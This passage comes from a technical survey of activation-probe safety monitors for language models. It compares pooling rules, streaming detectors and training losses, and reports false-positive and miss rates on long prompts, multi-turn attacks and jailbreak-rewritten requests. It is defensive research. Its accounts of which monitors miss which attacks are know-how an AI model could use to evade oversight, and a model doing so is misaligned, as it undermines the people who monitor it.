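| Attention | Hard maximum | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
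| Hard maximum | Hard maximum | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | Hard maximum | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Attention, long prompts included | Attention | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

On short prompts, the pooling rule matters fairly little once each probe has its own threshold. The false positive rates of the mean probe and the moving-average probe differ by 0.04 percentage points, and their miss rates differ by about two points. On long prompts, the mean probe flags only 0.87% of attacks and 0.5% of benign prompts, so an alarm at that threshold is very weak evidence of an attack. The moving-average probe flags nearly every attack, but also about one benign prompt in seven.

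The attention probe fails in the same way as the mean probe. In Kramár and colleagues' results, it raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed 87.88% of the attacks, although they write that it overtriggers on long inputs. It misses attacks because a harmful passage's share of the total attention weight shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens, and each gets $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of an ordinary token. The passage has 75% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a text of 900,000 tokens, where the score depends almost entirely on the ordinary tokens. Training on short prompts doesn't require the probe's weights to be large enough to prevent this.

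Rolling attention limits the dilution by computing the weighted average within each ten-token window and taking the highest average. Only nearby tokens can reduce a passage's weight, and a single token determines the score only if it gets nearly all the weight in its window. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for further experiments.

Training with the maximum doesn't fix the length problem. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 tokens and 4.9 for a million. Because the developer trains the probe and sets its threshold on maxima over short prompts, long prompts tend to exceed the threshold by chance. The design tested here, MultiMax, scores every token with several heads and adds up the highest score from each. With 20 heads instead of the default 10, twice as many maxima increase with length. This may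 partly explain why false positives rose from 7.76% to 82.14%, although results for these probes also varied a lot between random seeds.

We can also use the formula for the effective number of tokens to compare drift across probes. Here it gives the number of independent short prompts that would together have the same chance of a false alarm as one long prompt. It is about 2 for rolling attention, 14 for the moving average, 27 for the maximum-trained probe, 30 for the attention-trained probe scored by its maximum, and 150 for the 20-head probe. Rolling attention therefore has a much smaller length penalty than the rest, and its good result isn't just due to a strict threshold.

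The plain attention probe had about the same error rates on long prompts as rolling attention when its training data included long prompts, but training took 22 times as much compute. So attention pooling can work on very long inputs if the probe is trained on them.

Small differences in the columns for long prompts don't mean much. A false-positive rate of 1.23% is 10 prompts out of 812, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 2.3%. Kramár and colleagues list 1,718 long test attacks, but elsewhere report that only 436 remained after they removed those whose harmful request also appeared in the training data. If the rates are based on 436 attacks, the difference between missing 1.73% and missing 3.03% is at most six prompts.

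Long prompts are hard for language models too. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini models to classify the same inputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, the larger 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%, and the small Flash Lite missed 55.41%. All three had false positive rates below 1%.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search for new probe designs. The best design takes both the highest and the lowest value of each feature over the text, and had 1.72% false positives and 4.76% misses on long prompts. They trained its weights only on short prompts, but the search used errors on some long prompts as feedback. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than those of rolling attention that a design can handle lengths its developers never tried.

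### Separating pooling, length and content

The long prompts differ from the short ones in content as well as length. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on benign prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding requests, and the long versions add hundreds of thousands of tokens of source code. If a probe reacts to something in that code, such as a function that opens network connections, its false-positive rate will rise because of the content as well as the length. A test that better isolated length would pad the same requests with the same kind of code to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

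The padding also affects the miss rates. A probe that flags 44% of benign prompts because of their padding will flag many attacks for the same reason, whether or not it responds to the harmful request. The attention-trained probe's 0.0% miss rate when scored by its maximum therefore overstates how well it detects attacks. The long attacks may also be easier to detect than the short ones, because they come from different requests.

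Another test set shows the effect of content without the extreme length. It consists of synthetic conversations about cybersecurity that resemble gradual attacks but never become malicious. Switching the pooling rule at test time was disastrous here:

| Pooling in training | Pooling in scoring | Benign conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 8.20% | 63.32% |
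| Mean | Maximum of moving average | 75.41% | 5.41% |
| Attention | Attention | 3.28% | 35.91% |
| Attention | Hard maximum | 70.49% | 2.70% |
| Rolling attention | Rolling attention | 11.48% | 26.25% |
| Hard maximum | Hard maximum | 3.28% | 30.50% |

A long conversation about security will probably mention an exploit or a stolen password at some point, and one such mention can be enough for max pooling to flag the whole conversation. All the false-positive rates are multiples of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 benign conversations, but the difference between 3% and 70% is far too large to be chance.

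Training the probe with the same rule used to score it helped in this case. The probe trained and scored by its maximum flagged 3.28% of the benign conversations, compared with 70.49% for the probe trained with attention and scored the same way. It also missed more attacks, but not nearly enough to cancel the gain. On the million-token prompts, the same change reduced false positives from 43.97% to 7.76%, still 26 times the probe's rate on short prompts. A developer who trains with the deployed pooling rule can therefore expect fewer false alarms from suspicious words, but still has to deal with long prompts separately.

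A second set of results helps separate the damage caused by the threshold from the damage caused by the ranking. In these, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50 times as heavily as a missed attack, rather than 10 times, which favours higher thresholds. For the attention-trained probe scored by its maximum, false positives on long inputs fell from 43.97% to 3.82%, and misses rose only to 2.16%. For the moving-average probe, false positives fell from 13.55% to 4.19% and misses rose from 1.73% to 4.76%.

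Both probes can therefore separate most long attacks from long benign prompts, but their original thresholds were too low for such lengths. The mean probe, by contrast, raised no false alarms on long prompts under the stricter weighting but missed every attack. Neither setting shows how it would perform with a much lower threshold chosen for long prompts, but nothing in these results suggests that it would do well.

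The stricter thresholds raised the miss rate on short attacks from 8.35% to 24.13% for the attention-trained probe and from 11.37% to 18.10% for the moving average. A single threshold for all lengths is either too low for long prompts or too high for short ones, so a separate threshold for each range of lengths is worth having when pooling by maximum as well as by average. Separate thresholds would not fix the moving average's false positives on benign security conversations, however. At the stricter threshold, it still flagged 67.21% of them, compared with 0.35% of ordinary short prompts.

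This comparison is imperfect because the new weighting could also change which seed was kept. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The seed evidently changed for one 20-head rolling probe scored by its hard maximum, because its false-positive rate on long inputs rose from 6.53% to 19.33%, and a stricter threshold on the same probe can't raise that rate. This shows that seeds that look good on short prompts can behave very differently on long ones, so developers should choose between seeds using data that includes long inputs.

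### Finished and streamed responses

The Gemini probes classify prompts, which are complete when the probe runs, but a response monitor may have to act while the model is still generating text.

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two such monitors on responses from three open-weight models of about 8 billion parameters. Kelp, published in 2025, passes each token's activation through a small recurrent network and gives a probability of harm after every token. The paper's own monitor, also called TRACE, uses a recurrent network too. The responses and their safety labels came from two collections, WildGuard and S-Eval. The table shows the share of safe responses flagged at a threshold of 0.5, first using only the monitor's output for the finished response, then counting an alarm at any token.

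| Responses | Kelp, finished | Kelp, streamed | TRACE, finished | TRACE, streamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, WildGuard | 2.6% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama, WildGuard | 3.0% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| InternLM, WildGuard | 3.7% | 6.7% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen, S-Eval | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Llama, S-Eval | 7.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| InternLM, S-Eval | 3.6% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% |

Kelp uses the same output layer, or head, to judge finished and streamed responses. For a finished response it takes the probability at the last token, and for a streamed one it takes the highest probability so far. By the end of a response, the streaming score can never be lower than the final one, so streaming can only add alarms. On the Qwen responses from WildGuard, the probability for about 70 of the 1,441 safe responses rose above the threshold at some point but ended below it. A developer who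 tested only finished responses would miss these false alarms, which nearly triple the false-alarm rate.

The F1 scores and class sizes that Garg and colleagues report imply that Kelp also detected more harmful responses when streaming, about 93% compared with 82% for finished responses on the same data. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.980 to 0.975, and in the other five cases it moved by 0.006 or less. So the maximum ranks responses almost as well as the last token does, and most of the extra false alarms come from keeping the threshold at 0.5. A higher threshold for streaming would remove many of them but modestly reduce detection.

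TRACE has two heads on one recurrent network, so its columns compare separately trained outputs. One head judges the finished response. The other gives each token a small probability and combines these into a running risk with the noisy-or formula. This risk can never fall, so the head flags a response during streaming exactly when the risk at the last token exceeds the threshold, and Garg and colleagues train it on that final value. This is probably why TRACE's two columns differ by less than one percentage point, although the figures don't show how a single TRACE head would perform at both jobs.

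Accumulated risk is also sensitive to length, because small probabilities add up over many tokens. A long, harmless answer can raise an alarm even if none of its tokens is suspicious.

Garg and colleagues also reset each monitor's threshold to keep false positives at or below 5% on validation data, and sorted the safe responses by length into five equal groups. On S-Eval, most of both monitors' false positives were in the longest fifth. The pattern on WildGuard was less uniform. An average false-positive rate of 5% could therefore mean a rate well above 10% for people who ask for long answers.

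Length may not be the only cause. When Garg and colleagues ran the models again on the S-Eval prompts whose original responses were safe, between 50% and 85% of the new responses were refusals, depending on the model. Refusals are usually short and easy to recognise as safe. In the longest responses, the model is more likely to have engaged with a sensitive request, and such responses could be harder for a monitor to classify at any length. On the WildGuard prompts, where the length pattern was weaker, only 23% to 31% of the new responses were refusals. Comparing long and short safe responses that aren't refusals would help separate the two explanations.

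The Kelp figures come from a reimplementation by Garg and colleagues, who found that the original paper and its code disagree on several details. They followed the paper, and some of their results differ from the published ones. These discrepancies affect the comparison between Kelp and TRACE more than the comparison between Kelp's two columns, which were computed with the same weights.

### When a new rule changes the ranking

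Kelp lost little by switching from the last token to the maximum, but the same switch lowered AUROC by up to 0.10 in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. A likely reason is that their probes were trained only on the last token, while Kelp's network was trained on labels for the first ten tokens of a response as well as the last ten. This gave it some training in scoring safe tokens before the end.

They also averaged the activations and refit the probe on the averages, which changed the ranking far less. AUROC fell by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and rose by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, though none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that averaging does not hurt sentiment probes because sentiment is spread over a whole review, whereas the truth of an answer may not be clear until its end.

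In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, a probe fitted on averages and scored by its maximum, which is close to Cunningham and colleagues' design, never did better than reading the last token. This doesn't contradict the success of the moving average on bioweapons prompts. Sadeghi and Becker pooled over single answers or the first 120 words of a review, so there was little surrounding text to dilute the signal and little to gain from taking the maximum. They also used no smoothing.

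Changing the pooling rule at test time had a smaller effect in ordinary text classification. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on another model, Gemma 2 9B, to classify news topics, ethical judgements and similar properties, and tested them on the same kind of data. When they scored a rolling-attention probe by its hard maximum, the median AUROC across datasets fell from 0.979 to 0.976 with 10 heads and from 0.978 to 0.970 with 20. The largest loss was on commonsense moral judgements, where the 20-head probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.87.

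Length can also change the verdicts without changing the ranking. This happened with the yes-or-no probes in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, where averaging divides the signal by the length of the text. The typical prompt had about 18 tokens in a dataset of short factual statements and 195 in a dataset of film reviews, so the averaged feature was about ten times larger for the statements. Switching from averages to the last token didn't improve the AUROC on the short statements, but it lowered the share that one type of probe classified as true from 66% to 55%.

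### Which rule suits which monitor

For finished texts of about the same length as the training data, attention pooling is a good default. In the Gemma experiments it had a median AUROC of 0.983, slightly above rolling attention and the hard maximum. A plain mean is simpler and does about as well for properties spread over the whole text, such as sentiment. But it is a poor choice for requests hidden in other text, even at ordinary lengths. Kramár and colleagues' mean probe missed 70.48% of short attacks rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, while their attention probe missed 2.40%. Part of that gap may come from the training setup, which they had tuned for larger probes and which also produced poor linear probes in the Gemma experiments.

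When inputs may be far longer than anything in training, rolling attention has the best measured balance among the simple rules, but it missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. The hard maximum, applied to an attention-trained probe, missed only 3.94% of those stories but raised false alarms on most of the benign security conversations. A developer who can train on long inputs can keep plain attention, which had a slightly lower weighted error over all the test sets than rolling attention (2.38% against 2.64%).

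The moving average makes most sense as the first stage of a two-stage monitor, where a false alarm uses extra compute but does not interrupt the user. Cunningham and colleagues found that it was the best first stage when the whole system had to use less than 5% of the compute needed to run their largest classifier on everything. The probe that came closest to it adds a question to the end of each prompt about whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the last token. That probe ranked prompts about as well, but the model has to process the extra text every time, which by their illustrative figures takes 3% of the main model's compute instead of 0.1%.

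That advantage shrinks if traffic includes very long prompts, which are the most likely to raise a false alarm and take the most compute to check. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has 900,000 tokens and the others have 1,000 each. With the moving-average error rates in the Gemini tests, the first stage would send the second stage about 1% of benign prompts but 7% of benign tokens. The second stage would then use about seven times the compute a developer would expect from the share of prompts alone.

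For streaming, the running maximum is simple and tends to react early. On the WildGuard responses from InternLM, Kelp's median first alarm came 10.8% of the way through a detected response, against 17.0% for TRACE. Kelp caught fewer of the harmful responses (82.4% against 87.0%) but also had fewer false alarms. Kramár and colleagues show that attention can also run in a stream, storing only two numbers per head, the weighted average so far and the logarithm of the total weight. Each new token moves the average in proportion to its share of the total weight. But a running attention score can rise above the threshold and fall back, as Kelp's probability does, so a threshold chosen on finished responses will produce more false alarms than the developer intended.

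## Training the probe for the decision it will make

Training a probe with one pooling rule and scoring it with another can multiply its false alarms, as happened to the Gemini probes on benign security conversations. A developer can avoid part of this problem by training the probe for the decision it will make in deployment. The main obstacle is that a monitor that acts on single tokens would ideally be trained on labeled tokens, but most datasets have only one label per text. The developer can pay for finer labels or choose a training loss that works with text labels and still gives usable scores during generation.

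### Labels on tokens

A probe trained on token labels estimates, for each token, the probability that the token is positive. *Try training token-level probes*, a small 2025 experiment, applied this to false statements using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." Claude 3.5 Haiku then marked the false tokens in about 150 of the wrong answers. It skipped some tokens in roughly 10% of cases and marked nothing in 30%, so the researcher discarded those answers.

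The resulting probe mostly gave high scores to the wrong words and low scores to everything else. It missed some wrong words and had trouble with names that span several tokens, where Haiku's labels were also inconsistent. Surprisingly, it classified whole statements better than a mean probe, although it was trained on only 114 statements and the mean probe on over 600. Unlike a label on the whole statement, a label on "London" identifies the activation that made the statement false. A probe trained on copied labels did badly, because the early tokens of an answer don't indicate whether it will be false.

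This is encouraging but weak evidence. The two probes had different test statements, so the token probe's result may have been luck, and the researcher used test performance to choose how strongly to regularise each probe. The token probe worked only partly on a few statements in another format.

Token labels can also depend on information that the model doesn't have yet. In "The human heart has two chambers", the error is in the word "two", but the sentence isn't false until "chambers" appears. A probe that reads from left to right can't reliably flag "two", so for a streaming monitor it makes more sense to label "chambers".

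Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, collected token labels on a much larger scale. They asked language models for long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation and label it as supported or not. They gave every token in an unsupported entity the label 1.

These labels contain many errors. In a test with known errors inserted into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labeling system caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If those rates hold on real answers and one entity in five is fabricated, 44% of the entities labeled as fabricated are actually correct. Suppose too that the labeling errors are unrelated to the model's activations. If an entity with activation $x$ has probability $r(x)$ of being fabricated, the best output for a probe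 trained on these labels is then

$$0.158+0.648\,r(x).$$

An entity that is certainly correct should score 0.158, and one that is certainly fabricated should score 0.806. The ranking is preserved, but the scores are not probabilities of fabrication, much as with copied labels.

Labels on a span of tokens also tend to cover more than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses. One is the ordinary cross-entropy $\ell$ on every token, and the other applies it to the highest probability in each labeled span:

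$$(1-\omega)\sum_{t} a_t\,\ell(y_t,p_t)+\omega\sum_{\text{spans }j}\ell\Big(y_j,\max_{t\in j}p_t\Big).$$

The weight $a_t$ is 10 inside a labeled span and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens belong to no entity. The number $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so every token contributes at first, which keeps training stable, and later only the highest-scoring token in each span does. For a fabricated span of four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the token losses add up to 7.0 before weighting, but the span loss is 0.1. The probe can therefore learn to score only the wrong digits highly. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also combines token and span terms in its loss, but uses a small neural network instead of a linear probe.

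On Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had 0.71. Both figures come from ranking entities by their highest token score, so they don't measure how often a correct answer with dozens of entities would raise a false alarm. The labels are expensive, but a developer can reuse them, since answers labeled for one model also trained effective probes on other models. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but those trained on short answers did not work as well on long ones.

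### A streaming loss for text labels

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic trained a streaming probe without token labels. Each label covers a whole exchange, meaning the conversation together with the model's response, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Training starts by averaging the token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

$$\bar s_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}s_{t-k}.$$

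A stray token that scores 20 above its neighbours raises this average by only 1.25. Next, each window gets its own cross-entropy loss against the label of the whole exchange. The total is a weighted sum of these losses, with more weight on windows that score higher:

$$L=\sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar s_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar s_t/\varphi}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar s_{t'}/\varphi}}.$$

Anthropic set the temperature $\varphi$ to 1. To see what the weights do, take an exchange with 1,000 windows, of which 999 score −5 and one scores 3. (Real windows overlap, so their scores would change more gradually.)

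| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.00 | 1.29 |
| Benign | 0.01 | 2.29 |

Equal weights heavily penalize the probe for scoring the ordinary parts of a harmful exchange as harmless, but add almost no penalty for one confident false alarm in a benign exchange. A streaming monitor needs the opposite, because a single alarm blocks the rest of the response. The softmax weights make the penalty for the false alarm more than 200 times as large and greatly reduce the penalty for the ordinary parts.

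The weights also deal with openings that harmful and benign exchanges share, for which copied labels push the probability toward 0.5. A window with a very low score has almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless even when the exchange later becomes harmful. In a long exchange, the scores have to be very low for this to work. The 999 windows at −5 still have a quarter of the total weight, which accounts for most of the loss of 1.29. If they score −10, their share falls to 0.2% and the loss to 0.07. Weighting windows by the absolute size of their scores would not help, because a confident "harmless" before the harm appears would again produce a large loss.

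However, the scores are no longer forecasts. Even if half of the training exchanges that begin with a certain greeting turn out to be harmful, the probe can give the greeting a probability near zero. Such scores are fine for raising alarms but misleading for anyone who reads them as the chance that the conversation will become harmful.

Anthropic tested smoothing and softmax weights on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Every probe had a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations in the WildChat dataset, so the probes were compared at the same sequence-level refusal rate. Adding either smoothing or softmax weights reduced the number of successful attacks, and the probe with both did best, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Smoothing worked best with a window of around 16 tokens, and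 much longer windows did worse.

Anthropic also tried training on the highest probability so far, which matches the streaming decision more closely. This did worse than the softmax weights, even when Anthropic phased in the maximum gradually, as Obeso and colleagues do in their span loss. This is probably because only the highest-scoring position affects each update.

The 1.4% may be too low because Anthropic judged the harmfulness of the finished response but counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, possibly after the model had written most of the harmful text. The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned language models it was compared with.

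Anthropic trained with the sliding mean but deployed an exponential moving average, because it needs one stored number instead of the last 16 scores. They did not try the moving average in training. For independent tokens, a moving average with $\alpha=0.12$ varies about as much as the 16-token mean, but the two respond differently to the same text. A single token scoring 20 above its neighbours raises the moving average by 2.4 instead of 1.25, while a run of 16 tokens, each scoring 5 above the background, raises it by 4.3 instead of 5. The difference is modest, and the evaluation scores come from the moving average, so the thresholds match the deployed decision even if the weights don't match it exactly.

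### Averaging the highest windows

Softmax weighting can still let one window determine most of the loss. This is a problem for biologists and chemists, whose ordinary conversations contain the same terms as harmful requests. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, kept the 16-token windows but trained on the average of the $K$ highest window scores, with $K=8$:

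$$S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in\text{top }K}\bar s_t.$$

Each token belongs to 16 overlapping windows, so one extremely high token can raise all eight of the highest windows, and it raises $S$ by as much as it raises a single window. The rule is meant to raise an alarm only when several windows score high, but it filters out a lone spike no better than the sliding mean already does. It helps more when a few neighbouring tokens form a narrow peak, because eight consecutive windows cover 23 tokens.

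He and colleagues added a second term that penalises uneven scores in benign texts. Let $p_t=\sigma(\bar s_t/2)$, which is larger for more suspicious windows, and let $\mu$ be the average window score weighted by $p_t$. The penalty and the full loss are

$$V=\frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar s_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t},\qquad L=\ell\big(y,\sigma(S)\big)+0.01\,(1-y)\,V.$$

The factor $1-y$ removes the penalty from harmful texts, where a few suspicious passages among ordinary ones may be what the probe should find. Applying the penalty to all texts generally gave worse results.

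The table shows results on biological-weapons tests. It again uses Cunningham and colleagues' measure, the area under the ROC curve at low false-positive rates, in percent.

| Training loss | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted windows | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Softmax-weighted windows, variance penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 |
| Top 8 windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
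| Top 8 windows, variance penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging the top windows. He and colleagues also report that their method improves the true-positive rate by 35.55% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 35.55% figure is probably in percentage points, since the 16.80% improvement they report beside it is the difference between 65.35 and 82.15.

These scores average two test sets, and the gain was much larger on one than the other. On the first, which combines jailbreak attempts with ordinary WildChat conversations, the full method raised the score on Gemma only from 94.2 to 95.2. On the second, an in-house set of conversations about biology, the averages imply that the score rose from about 47 to 74. A simple softmax probe that reads the whole exchange nearly matched this on Gemma, scoring 73.1, but it scored far lower than the new method on the other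 two models.

The improvement from changing the loss was also smaller for chemical weapons, at 1.7 to 2.8 points on the three models. Giving the probe the outputs of the model's MLP layers (the feed-forward blocks between its attention layers) instead of the residual stream helped more, adding 6.6 to 12 points.

On general high-stakes conversations, which average about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the advantage nearly disappeared. The method scored 66.5 on Llama, compared with 65.9 for softmax-weighted windows, 67.1 for a mean probe and 69.7 for an attention probe. He and colleagues suggest that short texts leave less room for sustained evidence. They also note that the labels in these datasets follow a looser definition, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

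The variance penalty also doesn't help when a benign text scores high throughout, because the variance is then small. This fits the failures that He and colleagues describe. Their probe still performs poorly on long professional conversations full of technical terms, and it flagged questions about how to win a video game in which the player spreads a disease.

The deployed score is again a moving average, although training used the top eight windows. He and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.7 on the biological and chemical tests, and performance fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose, both for their loss and for softmax-weighted windows. The best value, 0.1, also gives the averaging span closest to the 16-token windows used in training. They attribute the drop to larger values giving more weight to recent tokens and so using less of the context.

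### Accumulating risk over a response

The streaming head of TRACE has no such gap between training and deployment. At each token, the detector of Garg and colleagues outputs a hazard $q_t$, which plays the part of the probability that harm begins at that token if it hasn't begun already. The noisy-or formula combines the hazards into a running risk:

$$R_t=1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i),\qquad R_t-R_{t-1}=q_t\,(1-R_{t-1}).$$

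Since neither factor in the second expression can be negative, the risk never falls, and its final value $R_T$ is also its highest. Garg and colleagues train with the cross-entropy between $R_T$ and the response's label. This requires only one label per response and trains the same quantity that decides whether the monitor raises an alarm.

But the label gives the detector no training signal about when to raise an alarm. A hazard of 0.9 at token 10 gives the same final risk, and so the same loss, as a hazard of 0.9 at token 500. Garg and colleagues warn that the point where the risk crosses the threshold doesn't show where harmful content starts. When they set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on validation data, TRACE and Kelp caught almost the same share of harmful InternLM responses from WildGuard. Kelp's median alarm came 3.7% of the way through the response, and TRACE's came at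 27.9%. TRACE was earlier in four of the other five comparisons, so the hazard loss doesn't always produce late alarms.

Length is a bigger difficulty because the risk passes 0.5 once the hazards add up to about 0.69, however long the response is. A safe response of 100 tokens stays below the threshold if its hazards average less than 0.7%, but one of 2,000 tokens needs an average below 0.035%. The detector has to learn to assign hazards small enough to keep even the longest safe responses it will score below the threshold.

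The starting hazard also matters. If every hazard began at 0.5, the risk would exceed 99.9% after ten tokens. Garg and colleagues instead choose the starting hazard so that a response of average length has a risk equal to the share of harmful responses in the training data. With an average length of 500 tokens and a share of 50%, that is 0.14% per token. Before any learning, a response of 100 tokens then has a risk of 13% and one of 2,000 tokens has a risk of 94%. Training has to correct this where longer responses aren't actually more likely to be harmful, so the training data should include long benign responses.

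TRACE also assigns each activation to one of 800 learned concepts, but this adds little to detection. On Qwen, a version without the concepts had a streaming F1 score of 0.844 on WildGuard and 0.934 on S-Eval, compared with 0.837 and 0.935 for the full detector. A developer could therefore use the hazard loss with a much simpler probe. It is unclear how much the loss contributes, because the ablations change the detector's inputs and concepts but not the loss.

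### Pooling features for finished responses

If the monitor can wait for the end of the response, it doesn't need a score for each token. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, train a hallucination detector that turns each token's activation $x_t$ into 256 features, takes the highest value of each feature over the response, and scores the result once:

$$u_t=\max(0,Wx_t),\qquad v_j=\max_t u_{t,j},\qquad S=w\cdot v.$$

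This lets the detector combine evidence from different tokens. Training uses one label per response and fits $W$ and $w$ together.

The researchers tested it on long answers (median about 740 tokens) from the dataset that Obeso and colleagues built. They counted an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities were unsupported. The table gives the AUROC on whole answers.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
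|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| Mean of the top 10% of token scores | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| Mean of each feature | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.783 | 0.739 |

Reading only the last token works poorly on answers of this length. Pooling features works better than pooling token scores, but the maximum beats the mean on only one of the two models. This may be partly because the label depends on the share of entities that are wrong, and a maximum can show that an answer contains an error but not how many. On four sets of short questions, where answers averaged 6 to 35 tokens, the maximum beat the mean for all three models tested.

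Comparing the 0.739 for the 70B model with the 0.87 that Obeso and colleagues report for the same model doesn't show which detector is better, because the first figure measures how well a detector ranks whole answers and the second how well it ranks single entities.

It matters a good deal whether the maximum is taken before or after computing features. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw activations first, it performed worse than the mean in 9 of 12 comparisons on short questions. Each entry of a raw activation means little by itself, so its highest value over a text is often uninformative, whereas features combine entries in ways that training has made useful for the task.

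The detector can update its 256 maxima as the model generates text, and it added a median of only 0.5% to the response time. However, some entries of $w$ can be negative, so the score may rise and then fall even though the maxima never fall. Training also used only complete answers, so scores on partial answers are untested. A developer who wanted to use the detector as a streaming monitor and act on its scores mid-answer would have to train it on partial answers too.

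### Choosing a training method

These studies don't support an overall ranking because they use different models, data and units. The choice depends mainly on which labels the developer has, how much of a positive text is positive, and whether the monitor must act before the response ends.

The problem is much easier when a large share of the tokens in harmful texts are harmful. If the share is 90% and the training data are balanced, copied labels give a harmless token a probability of only 0.09, compared with 0.49 when the share is 5%. With a high share, copying labels is reasonable even for a streaming monitor, except on openings common to harmful and benign texts.

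| Labels available | Positive-token share | Must act mid-generation | Training method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or spans | Low | Yes | Token loss, moving gradually to a span maximum | Expensive labels, often with errors |
| Tokens, for a few hundred texts | Low | No | Token loss, with token scores pooled afterwards | May not work on other kinds of text |
| Whole texts | Low, in one short passage | Yes | Sliding mean with softmax-weighted losses | Scores are not forecasts; technical terms cause false alarms |
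| Whole texts | Moderate, in sustained passages of long texts | Yes | Top windows, with a variance penalty on benign texts | Little or no gain on short texts |
| Whole texts | Low or moderate, with responses of similar length | Yes | Cumulative hazard | Risk builds up over long responses; alarms may come late |
| Whole texts | High | Yes | Copied labels with smoothed scores | Unreliable on shared openings |
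| Whole texts | Low, or evidence spread over several tokens | No | Maximum of learned features | No usable token scores |
| Whole texts | High | No | Mean activation | Misses short passages; unsafe on single tokens |

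## Adjusting scores for base rates

A probe's probabilities depend on the mix of examples in its training data. Often about half of the training texts are harmful, while in live traffic almost none are. A probability of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a much lower chance of harm in deployment than in training, and the size of the difference depends on whether the probe scored a token or a whole text.

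### Base rates of tokens and texts

If all texts have the same length, the base rate of positive tokens is the base rate of positive texts multiplied by the share of tokens in positive texts that are positive. If one text in 10,000 is positive and 1% of its tokens are positive, one token in a million is positive. If lengths differ, the token base rate is this product multiplied by the mean length of positive texts divided by the mean length of all texts. If positive texts were ten times as long as the average text, the token base rate in the example would rise to one in 100,000.

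Developers still have good reason to train on roughly balanced data. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss predicting wars from yearly data on pairs of countries, where only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were of countries at war. They show that researchers can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the rest without losing much precision. Collecting more than about two to five times as many non-events as events is seldom worthwhile, but the probabilities fitted to such a sample need a correction.

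### Shifting a logit to a new base rate

Let $\pi$ now be the base rate in the training data, and let $f_1(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ be how common an activation $x$ is among positive and negative cases. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a case with activation $x$ is positive are

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

If the base rate changes to $\pi'$ and nothing else does, only the first factor changes. Taking logarithms gives the corrected score:

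$$s'=s+\ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives this prior correction for any number of classes. For a linear probe, the correction changes only the constant $b$, so the ranking stays the same.

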